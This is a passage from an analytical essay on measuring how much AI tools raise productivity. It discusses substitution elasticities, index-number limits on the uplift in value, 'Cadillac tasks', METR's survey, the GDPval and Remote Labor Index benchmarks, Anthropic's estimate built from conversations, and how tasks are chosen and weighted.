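The second term works well for moderate speedups. If arithmetic stays at its old speed, the geometric mean of the week's speedups is 1.97, the true uplift at $\sigma = 0$ is 1.67, and the corrected approximation gives 1.64. With the thousandfold speedup on arithmetic included, the corrected approximation gives 0.61, which would mean that the tool had slowed the person down. Only the full formula is safe when speedups are this uneven.

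The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, and the evidence comes mostly from studies of industries, not of individual people's tasks. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that put the elasticity between a firm's inputs well below 1 and sometimes close to zero, at least over a few years. But firms within one industry are easy to substitute for each other. Tasks probably follow the same pattern, so the right $\sigma$ depends on how finely the work is divided.

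A single elasticity for the whole week can therefore mislead. Suppose the 12 hours of writing consist of six hours of reports and six of slides, and a new tool makes slides 10 times as fast but reports no faster. The speedup for writing is 1.8 if the person needs both in fixed proportions, and 5.5 if slides can replace reports with an elasticity of 2. With the rest of the week still at $\sigma = 0$, and arithmetic and coding sped up as before, the overall uplift is 2.15 in the first case and 2.82 in the second.

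## Allowing for changes in what people do

Analysts seldom know the elasticity of substitution between one person's tasks, but they can still use records of what the person did before and after getting a tool to put limits on the uplift in value. METR described the method in its May note on how people reallocate their time, and Cunningham and Whitfill supplied the proofs.

The lower limit is the uplift on old tasks, which for the invented week is 2.00. The upper limit is the uplift on new tasks, which makes the same comparison for the work that people choose once they have the tool:

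$$\text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j \, x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j \, x^1_j}$$

Here $x^1_j$ is how many times the person does task $j$ with the tool available, including tasks for which they don't use it. If $u(x)$ is the worth of a set of tasks $x$, the uplift in value is $u(x^1)/u(x^0)$. Under some conditions,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

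METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI in one version of the example, and five hours by hand and one with AI in the other. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so an equal split of time is always best, however long each task takes.

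| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old day | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New day | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours / 6 hours = 1.33 | 8 hours / 4.8 hours = 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours / 8 hours = 1.50 | 24 hours / 8 hours = 3.00 |

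METR gives these as gains of 33%, 41% and 50% for the smaller speedup, and 67%, 124% and 200% for the larger one. The choice of figure hardly matters for the smaller speedup, but for the larger one the same engineer could truthfully report an uplift of 1.67 or 3 for the same day's work.

### Why value lies between the two

The invented week has much wider limits. Suppose the person keeps the old timetable after getting the tool. Without it, the sums they now do in four hours would take 4,000 hours, the coding 64, the writing 18 and the meetings eight. The total is 4,090 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 102. If the person kept the timetable because it was the best use of the week, the substitution formula gives an uplift in value of 3.92.

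The lower limit of 2.00 comes from a plan the person could have followed with the tool. The old week's work now takes 20.004 hours, so in 40 hours the person could do 2.00 times as much of every task. If doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, this plan is worth 2.00 times the old week. The person preferred another plan, so that plan must be worth at least as much.

The upper limit comes from a plan the person could have followed without the tool. In 40 hours they could have done 1/102 of the new week's work, made up of 39 hours of sums and five minutes of meetings. This would have been worth 1/102 as much as the new week. They preferred the old week to this plan, so the new week can't be worth more than 102 times as much as the old one.

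Both steps assume that the person has the same aims and hours before and after, and always makes the best use of the time. They also assume that multiplying the amount of every task by some factor multiplies the total value by the same factor, which mathematicians call homogeneity of degree one. This last assumption often fails. If a team can't make full use of twice as many reports, doing 2.00 times as much of everything might be worth only 1.5 times as much, which is below the supposed lower limit.

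Cunningham and Whitfill therefore also define the uplift in value by time, as the least time needed to produce a given value without the tool, divided by the least time needed with it. In the reports example, this is still 2.00 if the person needs the tasks in fixed proportions, because matching the new output by hand would take twice as long. Without homogeneity, the uplift can depend on the value to be matched. The uplift on old tasks is then a lower limit if the target is the old week's value, and the uplift on new tasks is an upper limit if the target is the new week's value.

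Economists proved the same inequality for prices a century ago. A task's time corresponds to a good's price, and the 40 hours to a household's budget. The Laspeyres price index divides the cost of the old shopping basket at new prices by its cost at old prices, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket. Their reciprocals are the uplifts on old and new tasks, respectively. For the invented week, the Laspeyres index is 0.50 and the Paasche index is about 0.01.

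In 1924, the Russian economist A. A. Konüs defined the true cost-of-living index as the least money that buys a given standard of living at new prices, divided by the least that buys it at old prices. *On the Problem of the Purchasing Power of Money* (Diewert and Zelenyuk, 2023) translates a 1926 paper that Konüs wrote with the mathematician S. S. Byushgens. The 1926 paper includes the case in which people always spend the same share of their money on each good. The right index is then a geometric mean weighted by those shares, the same kind of mean that gives 3.92 for the week.

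In *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2021) recommends the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices as an approximation to the true index when the two are close. For METR's engineer, the geometric mean of the two uplifts exactly equals the uplift in value, 1.41 in one case and 2.24 in the other, because the engineer always splits the day equally between two tasks. For the invented week, the geometric mean is 14.3, nearly four times too high. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 1, the limits would be 2.00 and 6.99, and the uplift in value would be 2.38. The geometric mean is therefore no safer than either limit when the limits are far apart.

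Diewert also warns that daily price indices for a single household may be almost meaningless, because people stock up when things are cheap and consume them later. Work is similar, since an engineer may spend Monday in meetings and write all the week's code on Tuesday. It is more sensible to compare months or quarters than days.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap between the two limits is widest when people do many Cadillac tasks. This is METR's name for work that people do only because a tool made it quick, and that is worth little compared with the time it would have taken without the tool. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a program that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

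Tools that made tasks easier led people to do work like this long before AI. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, mentions PowerPoint, which led highly paid professionals to make their own slides badly, and email, which is much quicker than a letter but brought a flood of low-value messages.

Cunningham and Whitfill explain the problem with a demand curve, which shows how many times a person would do a task (horizontal axis) for each length of time it might take (vertical axis). The curve slopes down to the right because the person does the task more often when it takes less time. The gain from a tool is the area between the curve and the vertical axis, from the new time up to the old one. Multiplying the time saved by the old number of repetitions underestimates this gain, and multiplying it by the new number overestimates it. This assumes that a spare hour is always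 worth the same, for example because the person can spend it on leisure.

Suppose a data dashboard takes 30 hours to build by hand and one hour with an agent. Someone who never built any before now builds four a month. They would have been willing to spend at most six hours on the first, four on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth.

The four dashboards are worth 13 hours to this person and take four hours, so the gain is nine hours. The rectangle based on the old number of repetitions is zero, and the one based on the new number is 116 hours, nearly 13 times the real gain. Cunningham and Whitfill describe the curve for such a task as L-shaped, because it stays close to the vertical axis until the time per repetition is very short and then runs far out to the right. In an earlier post, Cunningham (2025) recommended tracing the whole curve when the time savings are large, because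 assuming a constant elasticity is risky.

*Measuring the Uplift from AI Tools When Speedups Differ Between Tasks* uses personal apps as an example. One of its authors began building them with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools hadn't saved enough time to make it worthwhile. He had done almost no personal software development before, and could now get in minutes what would once have taken him months. The authors say it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. They take his not having built such apps before as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time needed to build them.

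That evidence gives only an upper limit, because an app that nobody would spend two months on could still be worth three weeks. Kwa's argument gives a lower limit. People at METR mostly get speedups below 25x on their barely useful code, and they could have spent the same time on their main work. An hour with the agent must therefore be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding by hand, so each hour that the extra code would have taken by hand is worth at least 1/25 of an ordinary hour. Together, these limits put the value of Cadillac work between 4% and 100% of the time it would have taken by hand.

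People who use coding agents probably do a lot of extra work that they would not have done without AI. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. METR also checked eight code changes by one of its own employees and found that 3.5 of them were extra, accounting for 47% of the estimated time to code all eight by hand. If this person's transcripts showed a time-saving factor of 4 and the extra changes were worthless, the corrected factor would be 2.1.

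People who use chatbots seem to have changed their work less. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, or 17% where employers actively encouraged AI. It also cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant cut the time people spent on email but didn't change how many tasks they did or which ones. For users like these, the uplifts on old and new tasks should be similar.

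Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Leisure may also explain part of this gap. A survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved with generative AI and the change in their output, because they mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. The workers were more satisfied with their jobs, but an employer who counts output would see no uplift in value, so the uplift also depends on whether it is measured for the employer or the worker.

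### When the order fails

The inequality depends on people using their time well, and METR lists several reasons why they might not. People choose tasks based on the speedups they think AI gives them, and they may be wrong. Suppose METR's engineer believes that AI speeds up pull requests when it actually makes each one take 1.2 hours instead of one. The engineer switches to spending six hours on pull requests and two on documents. The uplift is then 0.91 on old tasks, 0.88 on new tasks and 0.79 in value. The two limits are now in reverse order, and the uplift in value is below both. The developers in METR's first trial similarly thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

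Habit can have the same effect. Suppose the person in the invented week needs the four tasks in fixed proportions but keeps the old timetable because the meetings are already in the calendar. They do a thousand times as many sums and four times as much code, but the same number of meetings, so the week is worth no more than before. The uplift in value is 1.00, half the supposed lower limit. With an unchanged timetable, the uplift can therefore be 3.92 or 1.00, depending on whether the person chose the timetable well.

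People also use tools to learn. An engineer might spend afternoons trying an agent on documents, where it saves no time yet, hoping the practice will help later. This adds more tasks with little speedup to the new mix, so the uplift on new tasks can fall below the uplift on old ones. Enjoyment usually has the opposite effect. Kwa thinks that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be, so people may write more code than is useful. This raises the uplift on new tasks while lowering the value.

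Another problem is that there is no agreed way to divide work into tasks. In the earlier example, the tool makes slides 10 times as fast but reports no faster, so the speedup on the old 12 hours of writing is 1.8. If the person still spends six hours on each, an analyst who times "writing" as a single task will find that the new 12 hours of work would take 66 hours by hand, a speedup of 5.5. Applying 5.5 to the old 12 hours gives a figure that looks like the uplift on old tasks but is about three times the true one, so it is no longer a lower limit. METR makes this objection to Anthropic's estimate from conversations.

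Even a randomised trial may not measure either limit. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably lie somewhere between old and new ones, because the developers chose them knowing that they might or might not be able to use AI.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April, METR asked technical workers about the value of their work as well as their speed. The 349 people whose answers it kept included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average and using AI agents for seven months.

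METR asked about value in three ways, defining it as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked for a fraction of the value, in a question designed so that someone who answered "two months" to the first should answer about a half. Separately, METR asked how much AI had changed the speed of their work.

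The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median speed gain was 3. People who answer a speed question by thinking of the tasks they do now are giving something like the uplift on new tasks, so METR had expected speed to come out higher, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. If someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up anything else, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, which is above the median speed gain. Either few respondents did such things, or they didn't count the speedups literally.

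METR asked one of the value questions for three dates. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. People gave the 2025 answer from memory a year later, so the growth from 2025 to 2026 may partly reflect how they remember the older tools.

In METR's consistency checks, the different measures of value correlated moderately with one another, but answers to the months and fraction questions, which should have matched, differed noticeably. METR expected the copies question to give larger numbers, since several people need time to coordinate, but didn't clearly find this. It also gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%, and removed the 10 of 359 respondents with the most points. Only about a third had no points. The median speed answer can change depending on how strict this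 filter is.

METR also compared the answers with responses to its question about giving up AI tools. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of salary to keep the tools for a month. This seems consistent with a substantial gain in value, but METR considers the evidence weak because it used a language model to estimate the salaries, and because employers receive most of the value that the tools create.

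Consistent answers can still be wrong, and unlike METR's first trial, the survey had no measured times to compare them with. The sample is also unusual. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, compared with a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts. People who finish a long survey about AI may have stronger views than those who ignore it. About 70% of respondents were paid, $200 on average.

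METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that they might know how much developers overestimated their gains in the first trial and correct for it, that they might overcorrect, or that they might do work that AI helps with less. It leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, the other groups' answers are probably too high.

The largest claims also look doubtful. Seven respondents gave a gain of at least 10 on two or more value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The last seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value. Removing these seven would barely change a median, though METR thinks other respondents might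 also have given lower answers if they had thought about the question for longer.

### Which question to ask

An office that has to process a fixed number of payslips needs the uplift on old tasks, because faster processing won't create more payslips. A company that wants to know how much more its researchers achieve needs the uplift in value. Neither should only ask people how many times faster they worked with AI today, because their answers describe the tasks they gave to the AI, which counts Cadillac tasks in full and leaves out the rest of the day.

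METR's months question is probably the best starting point for measuring value. It covers a definite period and is about equally valuable work instead of the same tasks, so people can leave out a dashboard they never needed. They may still find it hard to answer for a whole month. An interviewer could go through the month's main pieces of work and ask how long each would have taken without AI. For work the person would have skipped, the interviewer could also ask the longest they would have been willing to spend on it. The four dashboards in the earlier example would then count as 13 hours of work instead of 120.

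METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers as well, since they are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth to the company. They might be less biased, but they see less of the daily work and have no better evidence of what would have happened without AI. The number of people asked matters too. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing, and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

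Answers to questions about giving up AI tools would be more convincing if people actually lost access. METR proposes taking access away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, and asking employers what they would accept in exchange for giving up the tools. It also wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then.

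## Choosing and weighting tasks from real work

The same tool can look weak or strong depending on whose work it is used for. In the invented week, the speedups were 4 for coding, 1.5 for writing and 1 for meetings. Someone who writes for 36 hours and spends four in meetings needs 28 hours with the tool instead of 40, an uplift of 1.43. Someone who codes for 32 hours, writes for four and meets for four needs 14.7 hours, an uplift of 2.73.

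Researchers can't time all of a group's work, so they have to sample it, and the sampling method sets the weights. Suppose a researcher interrupts the person at ten random moments in the old week and notes the task each time. On average, one moment falls in arithmetic, four in coding, three in writing and two in meetings. The unweighted harmonic mean of the speedups for those ten tasks is 2.00, which is the correct uplift, because the kinds of work that took longer were sampled more often. If the researcher had instead drawn tasks at random from a list of finished work, a three-minute sum would have had the same chance of being picked as a two-day program.

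Choosing the tasks and choosing the weights are therefore nearly the same decision, and it comes before any measurement, even though the weights are used only in the final calculation. A researcher can correct a lopsided sample later, for example by counting its coding tasks half as much, but can't account for meetings if nobody timed one. Choosing weights after seeing the speedups also makes it too easy to get a preferred answer. With the four speedups in the invented week, the overall speedup could be anything from 1 (all weight on meetings) to 1,000 (all weight on arithmetic).

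### Sources of weights

| Source | A task counts for more when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Working-time records | people spend more hours on it | differences in what an hour is worth |
| O\*NET tasks with wages | its occupation has more workers or higher pay | work that the catalogue doesn't list |
| Project prices | a client paid more for it | work that nobody sells separately |
| Logs of AI use | people bring it to the AI more often | everything people do without AI |
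| Equal weights | never | the size of the task |

Hours are the natural weights for one person's uplift, but they are less suitable for a group whose members earn different amounts. Suppose a firm has a lawyer paid $150 an hour and a clerk paid $25, each working 40 hours, and a tool makes the lawyer 1.5 times as fast and the clerk 4 times as fast. The firm's uplift is 2.18 if all hours count equally and 1.65 if they are weighted by wage. The second figure is the relevant one for an employer looking at the wage bill.

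O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Workers in its surveys rate how often they do each task, but the ratings don't give hours, so time shares must come from another source. Counting tasks is a poor substitute. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that people used Claude for only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of the two, reading and entering data from documents, takes up the most time. For microbiologists, Claude covered half the tasks, but not the laboratory work that fills most of their day.

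Prices reflect what a client was willing to pay, so they are closer to value than wages are. But both prices and usage logs go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people were using Claude for a wider variety of things than before, and that the average conversation involved a slightly lower-wage task. An uplift figure weighted by such logs can change from one quarter to the next even if the speedups stay the same.

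Weighting all tasks equally lets whoever collected them determine how much each kind of work counts. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes work by Zora Wang and colleagues, who matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to American occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6% of employment but dominate the benchmarks, so a plain average would mostly describe programmers. Management gets 1.4% of the coverage, though 88% of its work is digital.

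### GDPval

Two sets of tasks published in autumn 2025 try to do better by starting from paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided the work was mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by O\*NET's ratings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into tasks.

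Patwardhan and colleagues used GDP and wages to choose occupations, but gave each occupation the same number of tasks, 30 in the full set and five in the public set of 220, regardless of how many people it employs. They also gave each task a dollar value, the expected hours times the occupation's median wage. The median value is $147 and the largest is about $32,000, yet a win on either task adds the same amount to a model's score. Equal weighting probably gives the models higher scores than weighting by hours would, because they did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer.

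The set leaves out physical work and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, conversation with other people or a lot of tacit knowledge. The instructions also supply the full context, which people at work often have to find themselves. When OpenAI cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse.

Experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated speedups under three assumptions about how an expert would use the models.

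| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The column that counts only the model's time ranks the four models in exactly the wrong order, because the weakest was also the quickest. The next column adds the expert's time. The expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and the expert rejects its result in 61% of cases and does the task by hand. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 over working by hand.

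Even if GPT-5 never failed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes on the average task, so the speedup could not exceed 3.6 without quicker reviews. But it is too harsh to assume, as this calculation does, that the expert starts from scratch after every loss, since the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was that it was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Nobody timed experts working this way, so the figures are only a guide to how much reviewing matters.

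More recent results on these tasks don't include new speedup estimates. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another and gives them Elo ratings, as used in chess. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would beat the reference model, rated 1,600, about 82% of the time. The ratings show that newer models are better than older ones, but they don't measure how many hours a professional would save, because the comparison doesn't include professionals.

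### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built the other set from freelance projects with real prices. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork because they had found O\*NET less suited to freelance work than to long-term occupations. They removed categories that needed physical labour (such as local photography), took a long time to judge (such as improving a site's search ranking) or did not work in their web-based grading system (such as back-end programming), which left 43. Freelancers sold them samples of past work, and after further checks the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis.

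The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. Here too, the headline score counts every project equally. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues also report two measures that use the prices. One is the total value of the projects that the AI completes. The other, which they call autoflation, is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle when the cheapest successful method does each project:

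$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(c^H_i, \, c^{AI}_i)}{\sum_i c^H_i}$$

Here $c^H_i$ is what the human charged for project $i$, and $c^{AI}_i$ is the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it, or infinity if none did. The fraction is a Laspeyres index, so its reciprocal is the uplift on old tasks, measured in money. The index leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on checking the work, so it overstates the uplift.

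Weighting projects equally can give very different results from weighting them by price. Suppose a bundle has nine projects at $200 and one at $5,000, and an AI charges $10 for each project it completes.

| The AI completes | Automation rate | Value completed | Autoflation | Uplift on old tasks, in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nine small projects | 90% | $1,800 | 25% | 1.34 |
| the one large project | 10% | $5,000 | 73% | 3.76 |

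Even a different definition of "cost saving" can change the weights unnoticed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page that accompanies the public rankings, describes a cost saving "averaged across all projects". A plain average of the ten savings would be 86% in the first row and 10% in the second, almost the reverse of the autoflation figures.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% at launch. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the latest Scale Labs table, Claude Opus 5.5 is at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50) and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92% (43), so first and second place are one project apart.

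Human judges still have to do the grading. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that it had calibrated on older models, the judge ranked newer models correctly but gave them automation rates two to three times as high as human judges did.

The Center also found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, unlike in GDPval and METR's software tasks. If this still holds, weighting the projects by hours would give roughly the same automation rate as counting them equally, and that rate can be roughly converted to uplift. If Opus 5.5 saved all the human time on 21.25% of the work and none on the rest, the uplift would be 1/(1 − 0.2125), or 1.27. But the client doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed, so every attempt has to be checked. If each check takes three hours and the average project takes 28.9 hours, the uplift would be 1.12. Partial help on the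 failed projects, which the benchmark doesn't measure, would raise it.

Judges preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's on 39% of the GDPval tasks, but accepted it on 1.67% of the Remote Labor Index projects (four out of 240). The tools available to the model and the standards of judging also differed, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference, but I doubt that anything else explains most of it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both sets to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole job.

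### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic's November 2025 estimate goes further than either set by turning speedups on individual tasks into a figure for the American economy. Anthropic had Claude match each of the 100,000 conversations to an O\*NET task. Claude estimated that the typical time saving was about 80%, a fivefold speedup. To weight the tasks, Claude also estimated how each occupation divides its time among its O\*NET tasks. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic multiplied these shares by the occupation's share of all American wages. It assumed no speedup for tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

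The last step multiplies each task's weight by the logarithm of its speedup and adds up the results. METR gives a short version, in which the tasks that people regularly use Claude for make up about 11% of the total weight:

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.11 \times 1.61 \approx 0.18$$

Anthropic assumed that everyone would adopt the tools over ten years. Spread over that period, this gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, nearly doubling the recent rate.

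Using logarithms with fixed weights again applies Hulten's theorem, which is exact only when the elasticity of substitution is 1. With the same inputs, it gives an uplift of 1.19. If people needed all tasks in fixed proportions, the uplift would be 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5), or 1.10. Weighting by the conversations alone would give 5, because each one is a task that someone brought to Claude. The gap between 5 and 1.19 comes almost entirely from the 89% of work that the conversations don't cover.

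Anthropic presented the result as an exercise rather than a prediction, with many caveats. Nobody had checked Claude's estimates against measured times for these conversations, and the estimates leave out work done outside the chat. O\*NET's task lists miss much of what matters in a job, such as relationships and judgment under uncertainty. The conversations came only from Anthropic's own chat service, where people tend to bring work they expect Claude to help with. The figure could also be too low, because the calculation holds AI at its 2025 abilities and ignores firms reorganising around AI and any acceleration of scientific research.

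The choice of which tasks to count mattered more than most of the other choices. Anthropic's January 2026 report drew on a million conversations, enough for many more rare tasks to appear at least a few times. It counted a task only if it appeared in at least 200 conversations, a threshold Anthropic chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. Anthropic calls this increase mechanical, and it is hard to believe that 15 conversations in a million show that a task now goes several times faster across a whole occupation. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to a task with 200 conversations.

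### Faster tasks inside each group

METR's main objection is that a single O\*NET entry can cover jobs with different speedups. The entry for translators covers reading written material, such as legal documents, scientific works or news reports, and rewriting it in another language. This includes both asking Claude to put a paragraph into French and translating a long contract. METR accepts that Claude might make the first job five times as fast, but doubts that this speedup applies to everything translators did before AI, because people move towards the jobs within the entry on which AI saves the most time. This can happen without changing the total hours spent on the entry, so a record of hours would not reveal it.

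Suppose translators used to spend 30 hours a week on long documents, where AI saves no time, and 10 hours on short passages, where it gives a speedup of 5. The same work now takes 32 hours, an uplift of 1.25. If Claude's logs contain only the short passages, an analyst who relies on them will apply the speedup of 5 to all 40 hours. If every group in Anthropic's estimate were like this, and people still needed the same mix of tasks within each group, the 0.18 would fall to 0.11 × ln 1.25, or 0.025. That is 0.25 percentage points of growth a year instead of 1.8.

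These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the true ones. METR's argument shows that a very high speedup in the logs can occur with almost no gain in value. It doesn't show that the gain is small, but it does mean that Anthropic's figure is not a lower limit on the gain, even though the O\*NET weights describe work before AI.

The January report deals with two other weaknesses. To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by the share of conversations in which Claude judged that the work had succeeded. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chat service, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. Anthropic also varied the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation. Before the correction for failures, the estimate is 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points with an elasticity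 of 1.5.

Neither change answers METR's objection, because the unit is still the O\*NET task and every job inside one gets the same speedup. The correction for failures comes closest. Anthropic suggests that it could represent workers who use AI only on the parts of a task where it works. That would be right if the success rate equalled the share of the old work that AI can do. But success rates come from the jobs people chose to bring to AI, and Anthropic warns that they will be too high if people avoid jobs they expect to fail. The translators might succeed in two thirds of their conversations even if AI helps with only a quarter of their old hours.

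Settling the question would require timing a random sample of the jobs translators did before they had AI, including those nobody would think of giving to Claude.

### A procedure for a new figure

The right task weights depend on the purpose of the measurement. An engineering firm with 200 staff that is deciding whether an AI tool is worth its licence fee wants to know how much less its existing work would cost, so it needs the uplift on old tasks, with hours weighted by wages. A freelancer's client would weight by project prices instead, and a developer deciding which of its model's common uses to improve could reasonably take the weights from usage logs.

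The firm then has to choose the population, meaning whose work it counts and over what period. A sensible choice is everything the 200 people did in the last full quarter before they had the tool, including meetings and site visits. A quarter is long enough to include the monthly accounts and the occasional tender. If nobody kept records from that time, the firm can use the current quarter, but the result will be closer to the uplift on new tasks, which include any Cadillac tasks.

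The firm should next draw its sample of tasks, before anyone measures a speedup. If timesheets exist, it can pick random hours from them and take the task each hour belongs to, so that a task's chance of selection is proportional to the time it takes. It should draw separately from each kind of work, so that rare but expensive kinds are included, then reweight the results to match each kind's true share of the work. Staff should not be able to swap out tasks they would hate to do without AI. If some refuse anyway, the firm should record the number of refusals and the hours involved.

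The firm should publish the weights and the separate speedups next to the overall figure, so that readers with a different mix of work can calculate their own uplift. For example, the writer and the programmer at the start of this section had uplifts of 1.43 and 2.73 from the same speedups because their mixes of work differed.

The firm should also try other reasonable weights, such as plain hours, equal weights or the previous year's timesheets. If the tool pays for itself under all of them, the choice hardly matters. If the answer changes, the firm knows which part of its work to measure more carefully. For work it could not sample, the firm can try extreme assumptions. Suppose the sample covers 36 of every 40 hours and shows an uplift of 2.00, so those 36 hours now take 18. If the tool does nothing for the other four, the total is 22 hours and the uplift is 1.82. If it cuts them to zero,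 the uplift is 2.22. The true figure lies between the two, unless the tool slows some of that work down.

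## Weighting all possible tasks

Arepo wanted to add up a tool's gains over all possible tasks, which requires a weight for everything a person could do, including things nobody has done yet. AI researchers have proposed several rules for setting such weights, mostly for scoring AI agents, but the same rules could apply to a person with a tool.

### Equal weights

The simplest rule is to count every task equally, but the resulting average depends on how someone divides the work into tasks, as splitting the arithmetic in the invented week showed. This is also true of the harmonic mean, and finer splits can produce almost any figure between 1 and 1,000.

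| How the list divides the week | Equally weighted harmonic mean | Old hours / new hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic split into 2 | 2.61 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic split into 100 | 51.1 | 2.00 |
| Meetings split into 100 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

Duplicates have the same effect as splits, and they get into test suites by accident. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a public leaderboard of 4,576 language models scored on six benchmarks, and estimated that the six scores carried only about 1.7 independent signals. Two of the benchmarks, a set of reasoning puzzles and a multi-subject exam, ranked the models in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in different groups of models. A plain average of the six scores therefore counts much the same ability several times.

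With infinitely many tasks, equal weights are impossible. If each task gets the same positive share, however small, the shares add up to more than 100%, and if each gets zero, they add up to 0%.

### No free lunch

Equal weights are possible when the set of problems is finite, but they can make every strategy perform equally well. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, and someone wants to find a prize by opening as few boxes as possible. If all eight possible arrangements count equally, the person finds a prize in the first box they open in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. These numbers are the same for every strategy, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

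This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert, who proved the first of them in the 1990s, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that all search methods perform equally well when every possible problem has the same weight. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing by the same amount on the others.

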